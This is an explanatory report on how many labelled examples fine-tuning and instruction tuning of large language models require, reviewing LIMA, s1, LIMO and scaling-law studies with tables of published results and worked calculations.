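# Fine-tuning large language models on small labelled datasets: how much data instruction tuning needs

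## What fine-tuning on labelled examples involves

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model. A large language model first learns language and facts from an enormous body of text. A company, hospital or research group may then train it a little more on examples of the work it wants done. Each example pairs an input with a label, which is an output that a person or another model has judged to be right. Labels take money and expert time to produce, so it matters how many a large model needs. Researchers have built training sets that serve much the same purpose but differ in size by a factor of thousands.

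### From raw text to labelled pairs

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Pretraining sets the parameters by running the model over raw text, comparing its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusting every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the label. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four models that Meta AI trained this way, with 6.7 to 65.2 billion parameters, on 1.0 to 1.4 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text competently but has not been trained to follow instructions.

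Supervised fine-tuning keeps the procedure and changes the data. The training set now consists of prompts, each with the response the model should give. One pair in the textbook by Xiao and Zhu (2026), *Foundations of Large Language Models*, has a prompt that asks for a French translation of "practice indeed helps" and the response "La pratique aide effectivement". The computer joins prompt and response into one sequence and runs the model over all of it, but counts only the response towards the error. The prompt tokens still serve as context; there is just no reason to make the model better at composing the user's requests. Following *CODEBLOCK* (2026), a paper on tuning models to write code, one can write the quantity that training drives down as

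$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K_n}\log P_\theta\big(r_{n,k}\mid q_n, r_{n,1},\dots,r_{n,k-1}\big)$$

N is the number of pairs, q_n is a prompt, r_n is its response, K_n is the number of tokens in that response, and T is the total number of tokens in all the responses. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the correct next token, given the prompt and the response so far. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens, so lower is better. If each French word above is one token and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the loss on that pair is 0.59. If training raises all four probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

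Training updates the model after each batch of examples, and one pass through the whole set is an epoch. Fine-tuning on a small dataset takes few updates compared with pretraining. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned the largest LLaMA model on 1,000 pairs for 15 epochs in batches of 32, or about 470 updates. Pretraining the same model took roughly 350,000 updates, in batches of four million tokens. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the model and trains a small number of parameters, usually added ones. Its best-known form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a trainable product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix.

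### One task or any task

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on varied instructions, so that the model follows new ones. Task-specific fine-tuning uses examples of a single task, such as translation or classification. Xiao and Zhu distinguish the two by what the model must generalise to. For a single task, the measure is the model's average score on new inputs with the instruction fixed, whereas for instruction tuning it is the average score on new combinations of instruction and input.

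The second aim looks harder, and early practitioners treated it that way. The FLAN collection, by Xiao and Zhu's count, holds 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks. But Zhou and colleagues produced a competitive assistant with only 1,000 examples. According to them, the base model can already do most of what users ask, and the examples only have to show it the style of a helpful answer. If they are right, the dataset doesn't need to cover every task.

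Tuning for a single task can be more demanding, because the examples may have to teach criteria unlike anything in the pretraining text, such as a firm's own rules for handling leasing documents. How many examples this takes depends on the task. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tripled the training set from 5,000 to 15,000 examples on two business tasks. The loss on held-out data fell by about 20% on one task and about 8% on the other. A figure from instruction tuning is therefore a poor guide to how many examples a particular classifier will need. The two kinds of tuning also overlap, since a model tuned only on mathematics may still write a poem when told to, as Xiao and Zhu note.

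### What counts as small

In this report, a small training set has between a few tens and a few thousand examples. Even a few tens may matter. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to their 1,000 examples, the model became much better at multi-turn conversation, although this doesn't show what 30 examples would do alone. O'Neill and colleagues used 5,000 examples in most of their runs, which is at the upper end of the range. In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied translation and summarisation with at least 8,000 examples for LoRA and at least 100,000 for full fine-tuning, so their curves must be extrapolated to cover small training sets.

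Counting examples can mislead because examples differ so much in length. The first four rows below show the datasets O'Neill and colleagues used, measured with the Qwen3 tokenizer. The last row is calculated from the lengths Zhou and colleagues list for their sources.

| Training set | Examples | Response tokens per example | Response tokens in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 5,000 | 167 | 0.8 million |
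| Leasing | 5,000 | 219 | 1.1 million |
| Security | 5,000 | 998 | 5.0 million |
| Documents | 5,000 | 3,019 | 15.1 million |
| Instruction tuning, mixed sources | 1,000 | about 685 | about 0.7 million |

The well-known set of a thousand examples contains nearly as much response text as five thousand support cases. Response length also varies widely within the set. Two hundred how-to articles, a fifth of the examples, supply more than half of the response tokens. Because the loss formula above averages over tokens, a long article affects the parameters far more than a one-line answer does.

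The size of a fine-tuning dataset can be counted in examples or in trained tokens, and it is not settled which count is the better guide to results. O'Neill and colleagues found that the number of trained tokens explained about 60% of the variation in final loss between runs, and that longer responses were associated with higher loss per token. But they had only four datasets, and the ones with long responses may have been harder. Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025) tested the question more directly in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, holding the total near 11,550 tokens while varying the number and length of examples. On a bias-detection task, about 171 longer examples gave a mean accuracy of 0.278 and about 455 shorter ones gave 0.294. The gap is small, and the models had at most a billion parameters, so the question remains open for larger models. Studies that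 give only one of the two counts are hard to compare with others.

### What counts as useful

Fine-tuning is useful if the tuned model does better on held-out cases (ones not used in training) than the untuned model does with a good prompt, without becoming unacceptably worse at other tasks.

A demanding test of fine-tuning is whether the tuned model outperforms the original model with a good prompt. Instructions take little effort to write, and a user can also put a few worked examples into the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, without changing the parameters. Beating a carelessly prompted model therefore proves very little. In the best-known results of Zhou and colleagues, human judges compared the tuned model with five other systems and found its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, a strong result for 2023. None of the five was the untuned LLaMA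 model with a careful prompt, so the comparison does not show how much the tuning itself contributed.

O'Neill and colleagues scored models before and after tuning with the evaluation that each customer used in production. The score rose by 0.32 to 0.66 on three of the four tasks but hardly changed on leasing, where the untuned models already did well. Another model had revised every training response until it passed that same evaluation, so the gain measures fit to the customer's specification and is not an independent measure of quality.

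The same experiment shows why the definition needs its second half. Training on any one of the tasks lowered the average score on each of the other three, by between 0.05 and 0.44. A firm that uses the model for a single task may not care, but a drop at the upper end of that range would make it unsuitable as a general assistant. No benchmark can determine how large a drop is acceptable, because that depends on how the model will be used.

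Lower loss does not always mean more useful answers. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for a given model, dataset and tuning method, runs with lower held-out loss generally earned better scores from the judge. This did not hold across model families. Before tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but still scored worse. Zhou and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and answer quality, so they picked their final model by hand. These findings complicate the dispute over how much data is needed, because much of the evidence that more data helps comes from loss curves, while the evidence that a thousand examples suffice comes from people's preferences between answers.

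### Why seven billion parameters

People customarily call an open model large, meaning awkward to train, when it has more than seven billion parameters. This convention comes partly from the sizes developers choose. The LLaMA models of 2023 came in nominal sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the smallest actually has 6.7 billion), and other developers released models to match. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked some 1,500 open models and found that those with 7 to 9 billion parameters drew 33.8% of all downloads, more than any other size group. Downloads are a rough measure, since automated systems fetch small models repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, with a minority of heavy users responsible for much of the rise.

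The other reason is the memory on graphics cards. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer card, while a 13-billion-parameter model needs 26 gigabytes and is too large. *GaLore* (2024), which presents a memory-saving training method, therefore targets training a 7-billion-parameter model on one such card and achieves this with 22 gigabytes.

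None of this has to do with how models respond to examples, and the studies that vary model size report no break at seven billion. O'Neill and colleagues tuned six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and fitted the loss with a smooth curve,

$$L(N) = L_\infty + A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where N is now the number of parameters, L∞ is a floor that no increase in size removes, and A and α are fitted constants. With LoRA, α came out between 0.31 and 0.40, depending on the dataset. Each doubling of size therefore removes about a fifth to a quarter of the loss above the floor, and the fitted curve has the same proportional fall from 4 to 8 billion as from 8 to 16. The benefit of extra examples was also nearly the same at 4, 8 and 14 billion.

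Zhang and colleagues also fitted smooth curves to models of 1 to 16 billion parameters. Some of their predictions for the 16-billion-parameter models were poor, which they attribute to the small number of model sizes used in the fit and the unstable pretraining of one of the large models. They do not propose a threshold. However, O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that six sizes are too few to rule out a modest kink.

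For many recent models, it is unclear which parameter count to compare with seven billion, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. One such model in the study by O'Neill and colleagues has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion for each token, but it responded to fine-tuning like an ordinary model with about 8.5 billion.

### The doubt and the three positions

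Tuning a model of this size on a thousand examples sounds like a mistake, for a statistical reason and a practical one.

The statistical worry with small datasets is overfitting, as when a curve with ten free coefficients passes through ten points but predicts the eleventh badly. Xiao and Zhu write that networks trained on labels from the start are conventionally expected to need more labelled data the more complex they are. That expectation doesn't account for pretraining. Judged by size alone, the model used by Zhou and colleagues should have memorised its thousand training responses and failed on everything else, because it had 65 million parameters for every example, or about 87,000 for every token of training text. When O'Neill and colleagues gave the same 5,000 examples to models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, the smaller one overfitted more.

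The main practical concern is graphics memory. Full fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, a popular open model, takes more than 60 gigabytes, according to *Panza* (2024), a paper on an email-writing assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Parameter-efficient methods reduce this to under 24 gigabytes for a model of that size.

Researchers and practitioners hold three positions on how much data fine-tuning needs. Zhou and colleagues argue that about a thousand good examples are enough, because a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and later tuning mainly teaches format and style. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues argue that more examples keep improving the result along a predictable curve, especially when the task is well defined. Others argue that anyone with only a few labels should prompt a large model without changing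 its parameters, or fine-tune a smaller one.

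## The case that a thousand good examples are enough

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that tuning teaches it, as Zhou and colleagues put it, "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution here is one part of everything the base model could plausibly write. Pretraining text contains sarcastic forum replies, exam papers without solutions and patient, well-organised answers. A base model may continue a question in any of these styles, and tuning makes it usually give the patient, well-organised answer.

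"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" argues that if tuning is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough. This depends on how much the model still has to learn. A model that had to learn chemistry from the training set would need examples covering chemistry, but one that already knows chemistry and lacks only the habit of answering helpfully could acquire that habit from examples about cooking. On this view, varied prompts answered in one consistent style should be more useful than a large number of similar ones, and a handful of examples in a new format should be enough to get the model to use it.

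### The LIMA experiment

To test this, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and poems, and 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the prompts and answers for the other 200 themselves. Much of the selection was based on style. A Stack Exchange answer needed a score of at least ten, but it also had to be between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long and could not use the first person or refer to other answers.

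"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned all the parameters of LLaMA 65B, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The model it tested, also called LIMA, is a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth of 15 epochs, chosen using 50 held-out prompts.

The test set had 300 prompts. For each one, crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another system's and chose the better one, or marked neither as significantly better. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. That is still close for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples, given that some of its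 rivals were commercial products whose makers may have had millions of real user prompts to train on.

The comparison with the fifth model, Alpaca 65B, bears most directly on the size of the training set. Zhou and colleagues made Alpaca 65B by tuning the same LLaMA model on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset, and the judges tended to prefer LIMA. But the two training sets differ in quality as well as size, since Alpaca's makers had generated their examples automatically. The comparison shows that 1,000 carefully prepared examples can beat 52,000 automatically generated ones, but the experiment didn't include a model trained on 52,000 carefully prepared examples.

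The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers and graded them against the prompts. Forty-four met the requirements, and 25 of those were excellent. Most of the 50 prompts resembled a training example in format, so the researchers separately graded answers to 20 prompts that did not. Four of those answers failed and nine were excellent, roughly the same quality as in the first set.

### Varying the examples

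A second set of experiments used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with ChatGPT grading the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where people ask many kinds of questions, gave clearly better results than training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality raised the grade by half a point. Zhou and colleagues also increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold, but the grade stayed flat.

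The flat curve is the most quoted of the three results, but it shows only that adding more of the same kind of example does not help, because all the extra examples came from the same source and went through the same filters. The paper itself links the diminishing returns to adding examples without adding variety. The wikiHow comparison is also limited because the two sites differ in more than the variety of their questions, as the researchers acknowledge.

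A footnote adds that the 7-billion-parameter model could learn from 1,000 examples, but that training was more stable with at least 2,000. The number of examples needed therefore varied with model size. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the same tendency in later work on reasoning, where the smallest training sets work best with the larger models.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from very small additions to the training data. An early version of LIMA could not reliably produce text with a specified structure, such as a marketing plan with named sections. Adding six examples with structural demands, none of them a marketing plan, largely fixed this. LIMA's training data also contained no dialogues, yet in ten test conversations 45.2% of its turns were excellent, although in six of the ten it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. After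 30 dialogues were added, ten written by the researchers and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, excellent turns rose to 76.1% and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. Thirty dialogues are probably too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it more likely had the ability already and the dialogues made it the default.

### From helpful answers to competition mathematics

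Until 2025 most researchers assumed that reasoning needed more examples, and they trained models to do mathematics on tens or hundreds of thousands of worked solutions. Early that year two groups tried about a thousand. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters that had already been instruction-tuned, and both tested their models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its 30 questions a year have whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so writing style doesn't affect the score.

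For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace for each, a long worked solution that includes the checks and false starts. They removed badly formatted questions, then any that Qwen2.5 models of 7 or 32 billion parameters could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring long traces. These questions and 384 examples from sources they trusted made up the final set of 1,000, which covers 50 subjects. Because the traces are long, the set holds 4.7 million tokens, over six times as many as LIMA's. Training for five epochs took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

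Fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning traces raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% with budget forcing, in which the software stops the model from ending its reasoning and appends the word "Wait" so that it continues. OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model of late 2024, scored 44.6%. A grader found only 53.6% of the training traces correct. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. They suggest that the model gained this ability in pretraining and that fine-tuning activates it, and they compare this idea to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

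The other group was a laboratory in Shanghai whose code repository, GAIR's *LIMO* (2025), lists a release of 817 examples in February 2025 and a revised set of 800 in July. To build the revised set, Ye, Huang and colleagues (*LIMO*, 2025) began with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve within four attempts, then kept only those that a stronger model solved between one and three times in 32 attempts, which left 2,125. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote solutions, which the researchers scored with a simple formula. Length made up 30% of the score, and the rest came from the frequency of words such as "verify", "perhaps" and "therefore", which the researchers took as signs of checking, exploring and connecting steps. They then ranked the best solution to each problem and used the top 800 as the training set.

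Tuning on these 800 examples raised the AIME 2024 score from 16.5% to 63.3%. (The two groups report different starting scores for the same model because they sampled its answers differently.) On MATH500, an easier set of 500 competition problems, the score rose from 79.4% to 95.6%. Tuning instead on 100,000 ordinary solutions from a public collection, written in the wrong manner, lowered the AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%.

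### How much the selection mattered

Both groups credit careful selection, and Muennighoff and colleagues tested its effect. On the 2024 AIME, 1,000 random examples from their pool gave 36.7%, the selected 1,000 gave 50.0%, and the full pool of about 59,000 gave 53.3%. Training took 394 processor-hours on the full pool and seven on the selected set. However, the test has only 30 questions, so these scores correspond to 11, 15 and 16 correct answers. Their 95% interval puts the full pool anywhere from 13 points worse than the selected set to 20 points better. It is fair to read the scores as showing "no substantial gain" from the other 58,000 examples, but they are also compatible with a large gain.

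The figures for LIMO show something similar. Ye and colleagues trained on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 of their ranked problems. Their AIME scores rose from 57.5% with 400 examples to 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. The first doubling added 5.8 points, and the increase from 800 to 2,000 added nearly five points per doubling, even though the later examples ranked lower on the team's own quality measure. Ye and colleagues describe an early plateau, but these scores do not establish one, though it may exist somewhere beyond 2,000 examples.

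In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (April 2025), Sun, Zhou and colleagues independently re-tested the models, averaging each model's results over eight attempts at every AIME 2024 question because a single run can overstate a model's accuracy. They also trained the same Qwen model on 1,000 long DeepSeek-R1 solutions spread evenly over seven branches of mathematics. They removed wrong answers but did not select for difficulty or style.

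| Examples used to tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Number | Average score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.6% |
| s1: selected questions, Gemini traces | 1,000 | 35.8% |
| s1.1: the same questions, DeepSeek-R1 traces | 1,000 | 56.3% |
| LIMO, selected | 817 | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces without special selection | 1,000 | 55.7% |
| OpenThinker-32B, a public model | about 114,000 | 64.2% |

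These results support the claim that a thousand examples are enough. That many nearly quadrupled the score, and a different group replicated the result with different data. The results weaken the claim that the examples need careful selection, because traces without special selection did as well as LIMO. Sun and colleagues built a set of about 1,000 examples to resemble the hard test questions, which raised accuracy on those questions from 28.4% to 33.6%, but doubling the ordinary set helped more.

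The model that wrote the solutions mattered a great deal. The second and third rows use the same questions and differ only in the traces, yet their scores are 20 points apart. In this setting, "good" examples seem to be long, explicit solutions from a strong reasoning model, and a random thousand of those is enough. Fine-tuning on five hundred gave 45.0%, and fine-tuning on a hundred gave 8.3%, which is worse than no tuning.

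The last row weakens one of LIMO's main comparisons. Ye and colleagues report that their 800 examples beat a public set of 114,000 reasoning traces, because the same Qwen model reached only 50.2% when they trained it on that set. But OpenThinker-32B, from the project that published those traces, reached 64.2% in the re-test. Eight hundred examples therefore achieve most of what 114,000 do, and the evidence that they achieve more is doubtful.

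The remaining gap is mostly on the harder questions. With 1,000 examples the model answered about 93% of the medium questions correctly and 28% of the hard ones. With 10,000 it reached 98% and 52%. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) points to the same pattern in earlier published scores, where models trained on small selected sets do better on the average AIME question but those trained on larger sets do better on the hardest.

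Some of the shortfall is unreliability. With eight attempts per question, LIMO solved about 88% of the questions at least once, almost as many as DeepSeek-R1 with 90%, but its average accuracy was 54% against 79%. This fits the hypothesis rather well, since the model has the ability but a thousand examples do not make the model use it every time. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) found a related weakness by starting models partway through a wrong line of reasoning. LIMO was the worst of the models tested at recovering, despite decent scores when it worked alone. In follow-up tests with 3-billion-parameter models, small training sets did not always make recovery worse, but they made it vary widely between training checkpoints.

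Other work supports the claim that the manner of reasoning matters more than the number of examples. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), cutting the written rationales in the training set from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by 1.2 points. However, both models were then trained with reinforcement learning, which may have narrowed the gap. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the claim, but it presents s1 as its own work and so adds no independent test. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports new experiments on base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Its results favour repeating a small set of long solutions over adding new ones.

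### Judges and style

Crowd workers in the LIMA study were free to prefer an answer for its tone and layout. LIMA asked them to imagine that they had asked the question and to choose the answer that best satisfied their needs, but did not ask them to check facts. The grading scale for the 7-billion-parameter experiments leans further towards style. An answer had to be detailed and insightful to score 5, and also had to make explicit use of headings, bullet points or numbered lists to score 6. More knowledge alone could not raise a score from 5 to 6, so the scale may partly explain why scores stayed flat as the number of training examples grew.

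This does little harm to the half of the hypothesis about style. If tuning teaches style, a test that responds to style is a reasonable way to measure how many examples it takes, and the result was about a thousand. The preference votes give almost no support to the half about knowledge. A worker's preference for LIMA's answer over DaVinci003's doesn't show that LIMA knows as much, and the votes comparing LIMA with Alpaca don't show whether more good examples would have made LIMA more accurate. The AIME results are a better test of that, because an answer scores only if the number is right.

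### Who wrote the prompts

The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, drawing on their own interests and those of their friends, and took the other 70 from Reddit. One group wrote training prompts and another wrote test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues admit that the groups had significant contact beforehand and came to share some assumptions. One training prompt asks how to cope with a first visit to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, which suggests that the prompts reflect the interests of machine-learning researchers.

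The number of prompts is the smaller problem. With 300 comparisons, the 43% against GPT-4 has a margin of error of about six points either way, so sampling error doesn't explain LIMA's standing against GPT-4 or DaVinci003. The dialogue result also looks more reliable than a sample of ten conversations would suggest. The version with 30 added dialogues was significantly better in seven conversations and tied in three. If the two versions were equally good, one of them would win all seven untied conversations about once in 64 tries. But the evidence is still only ten conversations, rated by the researchers themselves.

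The remaining claim is that a thousand examples can turn a strong base model into a capable assistant for the kinds of requests its makers thought of. This does not establish how well it would serve the general public, and Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product. An unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often produced a weak answer. The training set included 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

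### What the models already knew

Qwen2.5's developers had put a great deal of mathematics into its pretraining, so a thousand examples might do little for a model without it. Ye and colleagues tested this by giving the LIMO examples to Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and number of parameters but weaker pretraining data in mathematics and code. It scored 9.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 63.3% for Qwen2.5. Size also mattered, with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scoring 2.5% and the 72-billion-parameter model 68.3%.

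This restricts the claim to subjects that pretraining has covered thoroughly, such as school mathematics. It doesn't refute the claim, since Ye and colleagues make rich prior knowledge a condition of it. But pretraining doesn't cover a company's private rules at all, and nothing in the LIMA or LIMO results suggests that a thousand examples would be enough to teach them.

The restriction also risks making the argument circular, because success with a thousand examples can be taken to show that the ability was latent and failure to show that the model lacked the knowledge. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) notes that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined in this debate, and restates the hypothesis in information-theoretic terms. Some critics read the original hypothesis as predicting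 that performance would level off almost at once, and they have found many tasks on which it keeps rising through substantial further tuning. The Qwen1.5 comparison partly avoids the circularity, because the difference in pretraining data was documented before anyone tuned the two models.

In the mathematical work, the thousand examples were added to a model that had already been instruction-tuned on a larger set, whereas LIMA started from a base model. The examples also took a lot of work to produce. The s1 team generated 59,000 traces before choosing 1,000, and the LIMO team sifted tens of millions of problems for 800. The re-test by Sun and colleagues suggests that most of the sifting was unnecessary, which helps anyone with a strong reasoning model to write the solutions. But a thousand examples remain expensive for a hospital or law firm whose own experts have to write every label.

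## The case that more examples keep helping

In the LIMA study, adding more examples from the same source did not raise the helpfulness grade. But researchers who measure loss or count correct answers mostly find that models keep improving as the training set grows, often regularly enough to fit with a formula. These fitted curves are the main argument for collecting more than a thousand examples.

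### What a power law predicts

Most of the curves follow a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. For fine-tuning the usual form is

$$L(D) = \frac{A}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is the loss on test data, D is the number of examples, and A, β and E are fitted constants. E is a floor that no number of examples removes. The rest of the loss is reducible, and β sets how fast it shrinks. If β is 0.1, ten times as many examples leave 79% of the reducible loss, whether the step is from 1,000 to 10,000 or from 100,000 to a million. The curve never goes completely flat, but each further step of this kind needs ten times as many new labels as the one before.

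Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues studied curves of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), which compared fine-tuning with training from scratch, including transfer from ordinary language to computer code. Their results provide little evidence about small datasets because, as Lin, Huang and colleagues point out in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024), the smallest sample size was about 100,000.

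### Examples against model size

Zhang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked how the number of examples interacts with the size of the model. They pretrained one family of models on English and German and another on English and Chinese, each with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters. They then tuned the models to translate out of English or to summarise news articles in four languages. For each task they tried full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short run of vectors in front of every input. Each result is the average of three runs on different random subsets of the data. Their joint law is

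$$L(X, D) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

where D is again the number of examples, X is another factor such as the number of parameters in the model, and α is the exponent for that factor. They fitted the constants separately for each task and tuning method. (They label L as perplexity, but the fitted formula gives values below 1, which perplexity cannot take, so L is evidently its logarithm, the loss.)

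A well-known law for pretraining instead adds one term for model size and another for data. The multiplied form predicted held-out results slightly better on average, though not on summarisation. It implies that ten times more data removes the same share of the reducible loss whatever the model's size. O'Neill and colleagues found much the same on their business tasks.

The last two columns below are calculated from the published exponents.

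| Task | Method | α, model size | β, examples | Reducible loss removed by a model 8 times larger | Reducible loss removed by 10 times more examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Full fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.15 | 66% | 29% |
| English–German | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 53% | 17% |
| English–German | Prompt tuning | 0.40 | 0.051 | 56% | 11% |
| English–Chinese | Full fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.14 | 51% | 28% |
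| English–Chinese | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 48% | 6% |
| English–Chinese | Prompt tuning | 0.33 | 0.015 | 50% | 3% |
| Summarisation | Full fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.087 | 39% | 18% |
| Summarisation | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 20% | 7% |
| Summarisation | Prompt tuning | 0.10 | 0.025 | 19% | 6% |

In the English–German LoRA fit, ten times more data multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.081, or 0.83, a cut of about 17%. A model eight times larger multiplies it by 8^−0.36, or 0.47, a cut of about 53%. Matching the larger model with data alone would take about 10,000 times more examples, because 10,000^0.081 is roughly equal to 8^0.36. Someone starting with 8,000 sentence pairs would need around 80 million, and the largest English–German training set in the study had 4.5 million.

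Total loss falls by an even smaller percentage, because the floor of 0.62 makes up more than half of it. With the published constants, the 1-billion-parameter model's loss falls from about 1.19 with 10,000 examples to about 1.10 with 100,000. The law therefore supports the claim that more examples help, but on these tasks a larger model helps more, for anyone who can run one. Extra data may help more on other tasks. The English–German LoRA fit predicts that tripling the examples removes 8.5% of the reducible loss, whereas on one of O'Neill and colleagues' business tasks, tripling them removed about 20% of the total loss.

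### How far the joint law can be trusted

To test the law, Zhang and colleagues fitted it without the 16-billion-parameter models and the largest training sets, then predicted the losses for those held-out cases. For LoRA, the average error was about 0.005 on English–German and 0.026 on English–Chinese, with large errors for the 16-billion-parameter model on English–Chinese. The formula predicts that going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples lowers that model's loss by only about 0.02. The error is about as large as this improvement, so for LoRA on English–Chinese the formula does not reliably predict how much a large model gains from more data.

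Lower loss generally went with better output. In most sets of runs, the correlation between loss and automatic scores for translations and summaries was between about −0.8 and −0.99. The clearest exception was full fine-tuning on English–German translation across model sizes, where the correlation was only −0.18.

A more serious limit for anyone with few labels is that the curves start at 8,000 examples for LoRA and prompt tuning and at least 100,000 for full fine-tuning (a million for English–Chinese), so advice about a few thousand examples or fewer relies on extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues also mention unstable training and overfitting to the validation set as problems with small datasets.

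With only a few thousand examples, they recommend LoRA or prompt tuning. With somewhat more, they prefer LoRA because it trains more stably and gains more from extra data than prompt tuning, and with millions they recommend full fine-tuning. They estimated where one method overtakes another by extrapolating the fitted curves, and the crossing points for one task hardly carried over to the next. The general direction of their advice is plausible, since full fine-tuning has the highest β in every task and so gains most from extra data, but it doesn't give a dependable number of examples at which to switch methods.

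Zhang and colleagues don't dispute that a small set can work, and they cite the LIMA paper for "decent results" from few examples.

### Counting correct answers

Loss curves don't show whether extra examples make a model right more often. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured that directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned every parameter of base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families for three epochs on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or until the data ran out. The smallest models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest in each Llama family had 70 billion.

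The tasks were school mathematics problems (the GSM8K collection), programming, instructions with checkable requirements, and multi-step questions. A multi-step question needs two facts in sequence, such as who played a certain film role and what government post that person held. Accuracy P, in per cent, followed

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

with a and b fitted for each model and task. A larger b means a flatter curve. The accuracies below are calculated from the fitted constants for Llama-3 8B, so they are points on the smoothed curve and may differ from the measured scores.

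| Task | b | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7.66 | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Multi-step questions | 7.77 | 21% | 28% | 32% (all 2,700) |
| Programming | 23.43 | 33% | 36% | 39% |
| Instructions, Conifer training set | 11.90 | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Instructions, Dolly training set | 21.12 | 38% | 43% | 46% |

Mathematics clearly gains from more than a thousand examples. Programming gains much less, about three points from a fivefold increase. The two rows for instructions use the same test and model but different training sets. Conifer's prompts contain detailed constraints like those in the test, whereas Dolly's are ordinary questions such as how to start running. More examples helped with both sets, but on the fitted curves, 100 examples from the better-matched Conifer do about as well as 5,000 from Dolly.

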